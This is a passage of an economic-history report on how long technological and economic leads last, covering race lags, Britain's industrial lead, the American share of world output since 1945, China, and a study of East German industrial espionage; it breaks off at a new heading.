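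The economists' average also includes many countries that had little need for a technology or could not afford it. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* finds that advanced economies historically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average. In Comin and Hobijn's estimates, the median gap between the United States and Britain is only five years, and it is never more than six for technologies invented since 1880. That is much closer to Bostrom's range, although Britain was an ally with easy access to American products.

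Bostrom measures lags from the first country's success, while the economists measure them from the invention, which even the leading country may not have adopted right away. The average country adopted cars 46 years after their invention but only 31 years after the United States did. Bostrom also mostly dates a technology's arrival by a single successful test or launch, while the economists infer it from years of widespread use.

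When two rich powers both badly want a technology, Bostrom's range is the better starting point for estimating when the second will have a working example. It is less useful for predicting when the follower will have large numbers or match the leader's quality, which took far longer for nuclear arsenals and jet engines.

### What the lists leave out

People tend to call a contest a race when both sides are trying and the result is fairly close, so a list of races will probably contain too many short gaps. Bostrom's table does not include stealth aircraft, and adding their 34-year gap would raise the mean from 26 months to 80 months.

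Abandoned efforts are harder to include in an average. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon and gave up, so the American lead has no end date. This makes it impossible to calculate a mean, but a median only requires knowing that this gap is longer than the others. Adding both stealth and the Moon landing raises the median of Bostrom's gaps from 20 months to more than 42 months. His table does include one abandoned effort, a satellite launcher that South Africa tested in 1989 and later cancelled, but it lists a dash instead of a gap, so the average leaves it out.

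Secrecy can hide a lead altogether. In 1976 and 1978, academic researchers published two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers had known both ideas since the early 1970s, but the public did not find out until 1997, so any earlier list would have wrongly credited the academics with the lead. Leads in secret fields are probably more common than the published record suggests, though there is no good way to estimate how many are missing.

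Lists of races also omit ideas that spread almost at once. Bostrom notes that mathematicians usually publish their discoveries. He adds that these discoveries may resemble AI more closely than bombs and rockets do, because they need no new physical infrastructure. Including them would add many gaps close to zero. Omissions therefore bias the average in both directions, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

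A more basic objection is that most important technologies were not races. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison became rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The essay makes the same argument about cars and computers.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that the United States had led in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, through both world wars, and that Germany fought the second with more horses than trucks. Others answered that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so a lead in car technology would not have helped it much.

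The history of the car favours the second view. Carl Benz built his first car in Germany in 1885, and Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted cars 15 years later. A table of first dates would show this as a German lead, but Germany gained no lasting military advantage from it. The American advantage came later, from factories that could make cars and trucks in enormous numbers.

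## Britain's industrial lead in output statistics, 1750–1913

Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, 23% in 1880 and 14% in 1913. It became the largest manufacturing country only around 1860, and the United States probably passed it in the early 1890s, so by this measure its lead lasted a little over 30 years. In manufacturing output per head, Britain led for about 160 years.

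### Shares of world manufacturing

The economic historian Paul Bairoch published the best-known estimates in 1982. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the shares up to 1900, and the 1913 column also follows Bairoch.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
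| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

Bairoch counted handicrafts as well as factory goods, so China's millions of hand spinners and weavers kept it in first place until British factories caught up. China and South Asia's combined share of world manufacturing output fell from 57% in 1750 to 15% in 1880.

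Britain's share is highest in 1880 in Bairoch's estimates, but these cover only a few years, so the true peak could have come at any time between 1860 and 1900. If each country's output grew at a steady rate between the years Bairoch covered, the United States passed Britain in about 1893 and Germany in about 1910.

An older series, in the Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, gives Britain a much higher share in 1870, 31.8%, and 14.0% in 1913. Only 11% of the 1870 total is left for Asia and all other countries not listed separately, so the series presumably excludes most handicrafts. American industry is also larger relative to Britain's in this series. Interpolating in the same way suggests that the United States overtook Britain in about 1881 and Germany did so in about 1908. The German date is therefore fairly secure, but the American one could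 be wrong by a decade.

In 1913 the United States had about 98 million people, Germany 65 million and Britain 46 million. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints Bairoch's figures for manufacturing per head, on a scale that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. In 1913 the United States was at 126, Britain at 115 and Germany at 85. The United States made 2.4 times as much as Britain in total but only about 10% more per head. Germany had overtaken Britain in total but made about a quarter less per head. By this measure Britain was already slightly ahead of every other country in 1750, and the United States did not pass it until about 1910.

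### Total output and income per person

Total output includes farming and services as well as manufacturing. The shares in the next table follow the economist Angus Maddison's last estimates, which use purchasing power parity. The figures for output per person are in 2011 dollars and come from the 2020 version of the Maddison Project, which continues his work.

| | Share of world output, 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | Output per person, 1870 | 1913 |
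|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.2% | 9.0% | 8.2% | $5,829 | $8,212 |
| United States | 1.8% | 8.9% | 18.9% | $4,803 | $10,108 |
| Germany | 3.9% | 6.5% | 8.7% | $2,931 | $5,815 |

Britain never had the world's largest economy by total output. In 1870 China produced about 17% of world output and India about 12%, and the United States was about to pass Britain. Germany passed Britain around 1907. Britain's share of world output fell by only about a tenth between 1870 and 1913, so this series alone shows little decline.

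A third way to date the lead is to count how many years a follower lagged in income per person. Germany's income per person in 1913 was almost exactly Britain's in 1870, so Germany was 43 years behind. In 1870 it had been about 100 years behind, since Britain had reached the same income in about 1770. Between 1870 and 1913 the ratio of British to German income fell from 2.0 to 1.4, so Germany was catching up in relative income as well as in years.

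The 43-year lag depends on which estimates are used. In Maddison's own older figures, which are in 1990 dollars, the lag is about 30 years. Germany's income per person was $3,648 in 1913. Britain's was $3,190 in 1870 and then grew by about 1% a year, so it would have reached the German figure in about 1883. By either estimate, Germany was at least three decades behind Britain in income per person at about the time it overtook Britain in manufacturing.

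### How economic historians build the estimates

Nobody measured national output in 1800, so historians reconstruct it from surviving records. Broadberry (2022) describes the method for Britain in *British Economic Growth and Development*. For crops, researchers multiply the acreage by the yield per acre, which they take from farm accounts and inventories of dead farmers' property. They estimate iron output from the number of blast furnaces in use, tin from tax receipts, and book production from the titles in the British Library. Where they lack better data, they make assumptions, for example that housing grew at the same rate as the population. They then add up the sectors, using weights based on the structure of the economy in 1841.

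The estimates also cover different territory. Broadberry's main series excludes southern Ireland from 1870, while Bairoch's figures per head include all of Ireland. This matters because Ireland was much poorer than the rest of the United Kingdom and, before the famine of 1846, had over 30% of the UK population.

Comparing two countries is harder still, because historians also need to know what each currency could buy. *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* (Francis, 2022) describes two methods. One starts from a modern comparison of price levels and works backwards using each country's growth rate. The other compares incomes and prices directly in some past year. The two would agree if the data were perfect, but small errors build up over a long period. If one country's growth rate is wrong by 0.2 percentage points a year, the income comparison is wrong by about 25% over 110 years,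 more than the gap between British and American incomes in 1870.

The two methods disagree about Britain and the United States. Working backwards from 1990, Maddison found that the United States overtook Britain in income per person in the early twentieth century. Marianne Ward and John Devereux compared prices directly and concluded in 2003 that the United States was already ahead in the 1870s, but Broadberry disputed this. The Maddison Project now starts from a direct comparison for 1907–09, which put American incomes 26% above British ones, and works back to find the two countries level in 1880, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains. Bolt and van Zanden (2025) discuss how much such results depend on the choice of comparison in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*.

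Francis notes that other estimates, by Ward and Devereux, have Britain catching up with the United States between 1830 and 1870 and then falling back. If these are right, Britain may never have led the United States in income per person. IEA (2016), published by a London free-market think tank, gives the more usual view that Britain had the world's highest output per head in 1870, apart from Australia. Britain's lead over Germany is much more certain, because a gap of two to one is too large for errors of this size to eliminate.

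### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

Forethought uses the British case to suggest how much a lead in AI could raise the United States' share of world output. It says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and gives the figures in a footnote as 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900. It says a similar rise would take the American share from about 25% to about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so the calculation multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight.

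Maddison's figures do contain an eightfold rise, from 1.1% in 1500 to 9.0% in 1870, but 1500 is more than two and a half centuries before the industrial revolution. The multiple depends heavily on the starting date, and the last column repeats Forethought's calculation for each starting date.

| Starting year | Britain's share | Rise in share by 1870 | Implied American share, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
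| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.0 times | 73% |
| 1600 | 1.8% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.1 times | 51% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.7 times | 37% |

A threefold rise seems the fairest summary for total output, since counting from 1700 already includes several decades before the first cotton mills. Forethought's argument requires one country or trading bloc to produce more than half of world output, and a similar rise would only just take the United States past that share. About half of Britain's rise came from its population growing faster than the world's, and the rest from growth in relative income.

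Eightfold is a better description of manufacturing, where Britain's share rose 12-fold between 1750 and 1880.

### The bans on emigration and machinery exports

Britain tried to keep its technology at home. It banned craftsmen from emigrating to rival countries in 1719, mainly because it was losing iron founders and watchmakers, according to a book extract from Grove Atlantic. Later laws covered textile workers and machinery. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes one of the people Parliament was responding to, John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who spent decades collecting samples and recruiting English workmen for the French government. By the 1780s the bans also covered equipment for making metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather.

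The laws were hard to enforce. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found from the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort, that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time. He quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, a Sheffield emigrant who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he recited a satirical verse that blames such oaths on whoever demands them.

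Smugglers also took machines out of Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's research, notes that they loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Apart from an energetic consul in Philadelphia, Britain had few officials abroad who could identify offenders. The machines were also simple by modern standards, and a competent workshop could build a spinning jenny without foreign parts.

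The most famous emigrant was Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He sailed for America in 1789, posing as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown had bought locally made copies of British machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power, 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill.

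The power loom, the next important machine, reached the United States faster. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, studied it while touring British mills between 1810 and 1812. His company had its own version running in Massachusetts in 1814, when most British weavers still worked by hand.

Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery, though the Board of Trade could license some exports. In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the ban sacrificed machine makers to the manufacturers who used their machines. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843. By then the United States, France and Belgium had mechanised cotton industries, having acquired the main textile technologies while the bans were in force.

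The bans may still have caused some delay. Brown had money and machines but needed someone like Slater, and skilled workers might have come sooner if emigrating had been legal. The delay is hard to measure because British policy was only one of several obstacles. Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, found that market forces and technical constraints also determined when the Philadelphia region adopted each machine. In France, Napoleon's blockade helped by keeping British yarn out.

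### Railways, resources and chemistry

After 1843 Britain openly helped its rivals. Germany's first steam railway, opened in 1835, had used a locomotive from Newcastle and an English driver, and within about 20 years German factories were making most of the country's locomotives. British investors also paid for a large part of the world's railways. By 1914 they owned roughly £4 billion of foreign assets, about 40% of it in railways, and had invested more in the United States than in any other country.

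By 1913 American railways connected a continent, with more than ten times as much track as Britain's, so a factory in Ohio could sell to nearly 100 million people without crossing a customs border. American firms also had cheap coal, iron ore, copper and oil. Labour was expensive, so they had reason to design products that semi-skilled workers could make by machine in large numbers. In 1913 the United States made about four times as much steel as Britain, and Germany made more than twice as much.

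Germany had less land and fewer resources than the United States, but it had better technical education than Britain. Synthetic dyes are the standard example. William Perkin, an English student, discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, while working for August Hofmann, a German chemist. Hofmann went back to Germany in 1865, and German firms hired university chemists by the hundred and gave them laboratories. By 1913 Germany made well over three quarters of the world's synthetic dyes. Britain had started the industry, but Germany took the lead without needing to copy an established British one. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts less weight on industries like dyes and more on how widely a country spreads ordinary engineering skills.

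### Did Britain fail?

Britain's industrial decline was relative, as its output kept growing throughout this period. According to the Modern History Sourcebook, industrial production about doubled between 1865–74 and 1905–13. In Bairoch's figures, manufacturing per head rose by about a third between 1880 and 1913 and the population also grew by about a third, so total British manufacturing increased by roughly three quarters. Britain's share fell because world manufacturing almost tripled. People in Britain were mostly getting richer, with income per person rising by about 40% between 1870 and 1913.

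Some historians nevertheless think Britain should have done better. David Landes blamed complacent family firms that were slow to adopt new methods, and schools that taught too little science. Others have blamed London's financiers for sending abroad savings that British industry could have used.

Deirdre McCloskey replied in 1970 that Victorian businessmen had mostly taken the profitable opportunities open to them. British cotton mills kept using the mule, an older type of spinning machine, long after many American mills had changed to ring spinning, but Lancashire had plenty of skilled mule spinners, and mules were better for the fine yarn it specialised in. Financiers also had a reason to invest abroad, since foreign investments tended to pay more than British ones. Businessmen did make some mistakes. Several British chemical firms kept making soda by an old process well after a cheaper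 one was available, and Peter Lindert and Keith Trace calculated that this lost them a good deal of money.

Broadberry thinks other countries were bound to grow faster than Britain after 1870 because they were catching up, but that barriers to competition also slowed Britain's response to new technology. He finds that the United States and Germany overtook Britain in income per person without gaining much on it in manufacturing productivity. They gained more from improving services and from moving workers out of farming, a shift Britain had largely made already. About half of American workers were still in farming in 1870. For example, if other workers produce twice as much as farm workers, cutting farming's share of the workforce from a half to a third raises average output by 11%, even if neither group becomes more productive.

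Growth in Britain's manufacturing output per head slowed from about 1.5% a year between 1860 and 1880 to 0.85% a year between 1880 and 1913, while the United States and Germany grew by over 3.5% a year. If better schools and managers had kept Britain growing at its earlier rate, and nothing else had changed, its share of world manufacturing in 1913 would have been about 17% instead of 14%. That would have kept it ahead of Germany, but Britain would still have made only about half as much as the United States.

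## The American share of world output since 1945

In 2025 the United States produced 26% of the world's output at market exchange rates and 15% at purchasing power parity. The first figure is about the same as in 1980, but the second is little more than half of what it was in 1950. In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods. Its share of total output that year is often put at half too, but that is too high, at least at purchasing power parity.

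### Half of what?

A *Fortune* ranking of history's most powerful economic empires (2014) puts the American share of world output at 50% in about 1950. Von Drehle, in *American decline narrative far from reality*, puts it at more than a third in 1945. The higher figure probably began as an estimate of manufacturing alone. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy wrote that the United States accounted for more than half of the world's manufacturing but only about a third of its production of all goods. David McNally's *Global Slump*, quoted in the blog post *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), also gives half as the share of manufacturing. The diplomat George Kennan used a third version of the figure, for wealth, in a 1948 memorandum.

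Half is plausible for manufacturing. Bairoch's estimate for 1953 is 45%, and by then German and Japanese factories were running again.

Total output is harder to check because nobody has a good world figure for 1945. Maddison explains in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that he made no annual estimates for Africa before 1950. But his figures for other years make it very unlikely that America produced half the world's output in 1945. He put American output that year at about $1.64 trillion in 1990 dollars, so the rest of the world would have had to produce the same amount. His table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* puts the rest of the world's output at $2.19 trillion in 1913 and $3.88 trillion in 1950. Its output in 1945 would have had to be a quarter lower than in 1913, despite having about half a billion more people, and then more than double in five years.

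A reasonable estimate of the American share of world output in 1945 is about a third. The share was 30% if output in the rest of the world was already at its 1950 level, and 36% if it was a quarter below that level. By 1950 the American share was 27%, and later versions of the Maddison data, in 2011 dollars, still put it between 25% and 30%.

Even a one-third share partly reflects a temporary wartime peak. American Heritage reports that American output grew by 125% between 1940 and 1944, but that figure seems to include inflation. Maddison's inflation-adjusted estimate is about 84%. Much of the increase was weapons, which were hard to value because they had no ordinary market price. When the government stopped buying them, output fell by about a fifth in one year.

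The claim may be closer to the truth at exchange rates. The World Bank's figures at market exchange rates begin in 1960, when the American share was 40%, compared with 24% at purchasing power parity. If the ratio between the two measures was the same in 1945, a one-third share at purchasing power parity would be more than half at exchange rates. But European currencies were officially worth more in dollars before the devaluations of 1949, which would lower the American share, and few people could freely exchange currencies at the official rates.

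### Two series for one economy

The market-rate shares below come from World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for United States* and *Gross Domestic Product for World*, with the latest American figure from Trading Economics' *United States*. The shares at purchasing power parity are Maddison's up to 2000. The 2025 figures are from the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

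| Share of world output (%) | US, market rates | US, purchasing power parity | China, market rates | China, purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | no data | 27 | no data | 4 |
| 1960 | 40 | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| 1980 | 25 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
| 2000 | 30 | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| 2025 | 26 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

The change of source probably exaggerates the final drop in the American share at purchasing power parity. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, used IMF data throughout and found that the share fell from 22% in the mid-1980s to 16% in 2024. The UCLA NAID Center's *Methodology for NAID AI Agent* describes a similar switch in the center's own long series, from one version of the Maddison data to another between 2006 and 2008.

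American output in 2025 was about $31 trillion both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, because the dollar is the unit of account. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at purchasing power parity. Converting at market rates makes poor countries' output look small because haircuts, rent and bus fares are much cheaper there than in rich countries. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a worldwide comparison of prices, found that high prices raised North America's share at market rates by nearly ten percentage points.

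This difference in weights is much of the reason only one series shows a long decline. In 2000 China had 4% of world output at market rates and 12% at purchasing power parity. If its output had doubled while everything else stayed the same, the American share would have fallen by about one percentage point at market rates and by more than two at purchasing power parity. Fast growth in poor countries therefore barely affected the market-rate series until their economies had become fairly large.

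Exchange rates also affect the market-rate share. It rose from 25% in 1980 to 33% in 1985, mainly because high American interest rates made the dollar expensive, and was back below 25% by 1995. It reached 31% in 2001 and 21% in 2011. The fall from 40% in 1960 to 25% in 1980 also came mostly from changes in prices and exchange rates. If the market-rate share had fallen in the same proportion as the share at purchasing power parity, it would have been about 35% in 1980. The other ten points of the decline came from a weaker dollar and from prices rising faster abroad.

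Measured at market exchange rates, China has in effect taken Japan's place in the world economy since 1995. China's share of world output rose from 2% to 17% while Japan's fell from 18% to 4%, and the American share hardly changed. Part of Japan's fall is due to a weaker yen. Japan produces more than it did in 1995, but its output is worth about a fifth less in dollars. *IMF：日本GDP明年或降至全球第六* (张, 2026) reports that the IMF expects India and Britain to pass Japan in 2027, and that Japanese media blame the weak yen as well as slow growth.

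Market exchange rates are better for comparing how much oil or how many foreign machine tools a government could buy, because it has to pay for them at those rates. Purchasing power parity is better for comparing how many soldiers it could pay or how many power stations its own workers could build.

### Why the share fell

A country's share of world output equals its share of world population multiplied by its output per person relative to the world average. In 1950 the United States had 6.0% of the world's people and produced 4.5 times the average per person, which gives 27% of world output. By 1973 it had 5.4% of the people and produced 4.1 times the average per person, or 22% of world output. Both factors fell by about 10%, so about half of the decline came from the American population growing more slowly than the world's. The other half came from slower growth in output per person, which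 rose by 75% in the United States and 94% in the world.

If every other region had grown as fast as the United States over the same period, the American share would have stayed at 27%. In 1973 those regions produced about $3.1 trillion more, in 1990 dollars, than they would have at the American growth rate. Japan accounted for 28% of the extra output, Western Europe for 24%, Asia outside Japan and China for 15%, Latin America for 12%, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe for 12%, and China for only 5%. Latin America's contribution came nearly all from faster population growth, since its output per person grew hardly faster than America's.

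Recovery from the war and the end of American war production probably explain most of the fall in the American share of world output from about a third in 1945 to 27% in 1950. Recovery explains much less of what happened afterwards. Germany's income per person was 4% below its 1929 level in 1950, but almost three times the 1929 level in 1973. Some economists define recovery more broadly, as a return to the path a country would have followed without the war. But if German income per person had grown by 2% a year from 1929, it would have reached only about $9,700 by 1973, in 1990 dollars, and it was actually about $12,000.

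The rest was catch-up growth. Western Europe's income per person rose from 47% of the American level in 1950 to 68% in 1973, and Japan's rose from 20% to about 69%. Part of the gain came from millions of workers moving from farms to factories.

Between 1973 and 1998 the American share of world output, measured at purchasing power parity, stayed at 22%, even though China's rose from 5% to 11%. Instead, the former Soviet Union's share fell from 9% to 3% and Western Europe's from 26% to 21%. The American share started falling again only after 1998, mainly because of growth in China and India.

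### Helping the followers

After 1945 the American government largely encouraged its technology to spread to its allies, whereas Britain had tried until 1843 to stop its technology from leaving the country. Under the Marshall Plan the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, some of which paid for managers to train in American factories. It also helped negotiate lower tariffs through the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and supported Japan's entry in 1955, although Japan still protected many of its industries.

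American companies licensed their technology too. From 1952 Bell Laboratories' parent company sold licences to make transistors, one of them to the small Japanese firm that became Sony. A 1956 antitrust settlement required the parent company to license its existing patents to other American companies without charge. Japan also built American F-86 jet fighters under licence, which gave its engineers practice with a modern aircraft.

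The United States wanted strong allies against its rival, the Soviet Union, more than it wanted the largest possible lead over every other country. Von Drehle credits President Truman and his advisers with seeing that America would be safer alongside other strong economies. They also feared that poverty would help communist parties in Europe, and American exporters needed customers who could pay.

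The comparison that mattered most in the Cold War was between the Western and communist shares of world output, and it barely changed while the United States was supporting the economies of Western Europe and Japan. The United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 60% of the world's output in 1950 and 59% in 1973. The Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China produced about 17% in both years. The American lead shrank mainly relative to friendly countries, while the American government restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It is much less clear how much of European and Japanese growth American policy caused, since Western Europe was already recovering before the first Marshall aid arrived.

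Helping allies had a drawback, because they later became commercial competitors, as Japan did in memory chips. Helping a follower is riskier when it might become the main rival. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American companies invested heavily there.

### Has China overtaken the United States?

China's total output at purchasing power parity is now larger than that of the United States, though the date it moved ahead depends on the price survey used. Figures the IMF published in 2014 showed China passing the United States that year. New data later showed Chinese prices 18% higher than expected, which cut estimates of Chinese output by about 15%. After that revision, the OECD's *The United States and China are the two largest economies* put each country at around 16% of world output in 2017.

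At market exchange rates, China's economy is still well behind America's and has lost ground. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives IMF forecasts for 2026 of $32.6 trillion for the United States and $21.6 trillion for China. That puts China's output at about 66% of America's, down from more than 75% in 2021. The German article *BIP-Vergleich zeigt* (2026) notes that new forecasts depart from the assumption, common for years, that China would pass the United States.

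Those who see a transition tend to emphasise the long-run trend. The investor Ray Dalio theorises that financial and political orders break down in cycles, and that the winners set the rules for the next order. Fortune (2026) presents this theory alongside China's recovery from a negligible share of world output in the mid-twentieth century to about 19% in 2024. Only a few countries have ever been the leading power, so a theory of cycles rests on little evidence. China's high investment is a better argument for a transition. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, finds that China's share of world investment rose from 6% in 1992 to almost 30%, well above its share of output.

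The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks such totals exaggerate China's power. In *The power of nations* (2018), he argues that most indicators count the benefits of a large population but ignore its costs. A country has to feed, police and care for its people before it can spend anything on competing with rivals, so in his view its power depends on the resources left over. Large investments are not enough if each unit of input produces little.

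Net resources are hard to measure directly, so Beckley uses a rough substitute, total output multiplied by output per person (Y²/P, where Y is output and P is population). Britain and China in 1870 show why it might work. China's output was nearly twice Britain's, but its population was 11 times as large, so Britain scores about three times as high. China had already lost two wars to Britain by then. InDepthNews gives a similar example from Beckley's work, the war of 1937–39, when Japan had a smaller population than China but a much more productive economy. Beckley reports that, over 200 years, net measures predict the results of wars and disputes between great powers better than gross measures.

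On this measure the United States was still ahead of China in 2025, by a factor of 2.3 at purchasing power parity and about ten at market rates. This supports Beckley's claim that the American lead is larger than it looks, but gives less support to his view that the trends mostly favour America. At purchasing power parity, Maddison's figures put the lead at about 17 times in 1998, so it has shrunk enormously, even if his prices are not quite comparable with the IMF's. The formula also makes a fast-growing country rise faster, because it squares output. The trend at market rates fits Beckley's view better, since the lead has grown from about seven times in 2021.

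The formula is also somewhat arbitrary, because nobody has shown that output per person should count exactly as much as total output. A Carnegie Endowment paper warns that such scores give a false impression of clarity. In 1950 the United States scored almost ten times as high as the Soviet Union on Beckley's measure, but the Soviet Union had already ended the American nuclear monopoly and went on to match the American arsenal. A poor country can concentrate its resources on a few technologies if its government is willing to let people go without other things. That effort may be hard to sustain, as the later history of the Soviet economy suggests, but it can end a monopoly even if it doesn't last long.

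### The lead in output per worker

America's lead in output per worker has lasted much longer than its lead in total output at purchasing power parity. The Bush Center's *The foundations of U.S. economic preeminence, 1945-2025* compares the United States with ten other rich countries in 2023. American output per worker was about 25% above their average. The gap in output per hour was smaller, at 15%, because Americans work longer hours. In 1950, output per person in the United States was more than twice that of Western Europe. Most of this lead was gone by the 1970s, but the rest has persisted. A few small countries, such as Norway, now produce more per worker than the United States, though oil explains much of Norway's figure.

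China is much further behind. The IMF's shares imply that output per person in the United States was about three times China's in 2025 at purchasing power parity. The gap per worker is probably slightly larger, because a greater proportion of Chinese people have jobs. Maddison's figures put the ratio of output per person at almost nine in 1998. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 55 years to triple, so a threefold gap corresponds to a lag of about 55 years, compared with the 106 years that Comin and colleagues found for 2000.

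China could therefore pass the United States in total output while remaining decades behind in output per person, because it has four times as many people. Germany did much the same when it overtook Britain in manufacturing before 1914. A large total output can pay for a big research programme or navy even if the average worker is not very productive, but it is a poor measure of how close most of the country's firms are to the frontier.

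## Natural experiments on espionage, trade barriers and technology transfer

By the end of the Cold War, spying in the West had raised East Germany's industrial productivity by somewhere between 6% and 15%, but West German productivity was still nearly three times as high.

Historians cannot give an equally firm figure for the Soviet atomic bomb, because there was only one Soviet bomb programme and nobody can rerun it without the spies. Economists avoid this problem by using natural experiments. They look for an event, such as a blockade or a budget cut, that exposed some industries, regions or firms to a new influence more than others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. They then compare how much each group changed.

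Suppose a war shelters one region from foreign competition, and its spinning capacity grows from 10,000 spindles to 30,000. A similar region without shelter grows from 10,000 to 18,000. If the sheltered region would otherwise also have reached 18,000, shelter added 12,000 spindles. That assumption is usually the weak point, since the regions may have differed in other ways.

This method also measures a difference between groups, which may not equal the gain to the whole country. If 4,000 of the sheltered region's spindles had moved from the other region, each region would have had 22,000 without the move, and the country would have gained only 4,000.

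### East German spies

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used its keywords to match about 150,000 items to 16 industrial sectors. The paper then compared each East German sector's total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) with the same West German sector's between 1970 and 1989.

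The productivity gap narrowed more in sectors that had recently received more reports relative to their output. An extra 1.4 reports per million euros of output (one standard deviation) reduced the gap by about 7% over the next three years. The estimate accounts for each sector's usual trend, its patent applications and how far behind it already was.

The comparison could be misleading because the Stasi chose where to spy and might have concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation from informants already in place in 1970, whose positions could not reflect later priorities. They also used the loss of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the original analysis. The reports did not predict a narrowing of the gap between West Germany and any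 of 18 other developed countries, which they might have done if the result came from ups and downs in West German industry.

Most of the reports seem to have been useless. From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded many of them and rated under 3% of those "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect, and Glitz and Meyersson detected no effect from reports rated "valuable" or "average". Oddly, reports with low grades also seem to have helped a little, so either the grades or the estimates are rather noisy.

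Reports helped most where East Germany was close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, each report had about six times as much effect as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. In the quarter with the largest gaps, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The likely reason is that engineers need to know most of a technology already before they can learn the rest from a stolen document.

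### Why the gap stayed so large

The table shows how many times as productive West German industry was as East German industry, according to the 2017 estimates.

| | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sectors | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers, electronics and office equipment | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

About two thirds of the matched reports concerned computers and electronics, but East Germany still fell further behind in that sector. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for samples of the one-megabit memory chip and documents about it. The deliveries that the historian Kristie Macrakis traced arrived between May and September 1988. By then, more than half of the usual three years between generations of memory chips had passed.

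East Germany also had to keep spying to hold on to its gains. In Glitz and Meyersson's model, sectors that are further behind grow faster, so a sector without spies would have made up some of the difference in other ways. Their estimates imply that about half of any productivity gain from spying disappears every three years, while an average flow of reports adds about 4% over the same period. With a steady flow, the gain levels off at about 8%, where the 4 points lost every three years equal the 4 points added. Some of the apparent fading may be measurement error, because a sector whose productivity is measured too low in one year will seem to recover later. In that case, the true gain would be larger.

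Stolen technology partly replaced East German research. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the average sector would have applied for over 50% more patents without the stolen technology. Accounting for this lost research cuts the gain from about 8% to 6%.

The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), has a much larger estimate. It puts East German productivity, relative to West German, 13.3% lower without spying, so spying raised it by about 15%. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, instead reports that the productivity gap would have been 9.5% bigger without spying. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends on the method. The economists also compared sectors with one another, so they could have missed harm to the whole economy, such as a general loss of scientific openness.

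Even by the low estimate, spying returned far more than it cost. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports returns of roughly 10 billion euros a year. The last chief of the foreign intelligence service put its entire annual operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That probably leaves out many costs, such as salaries, but the returns would still be large if the true cost were ten times higher.

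### What spying does to the leader

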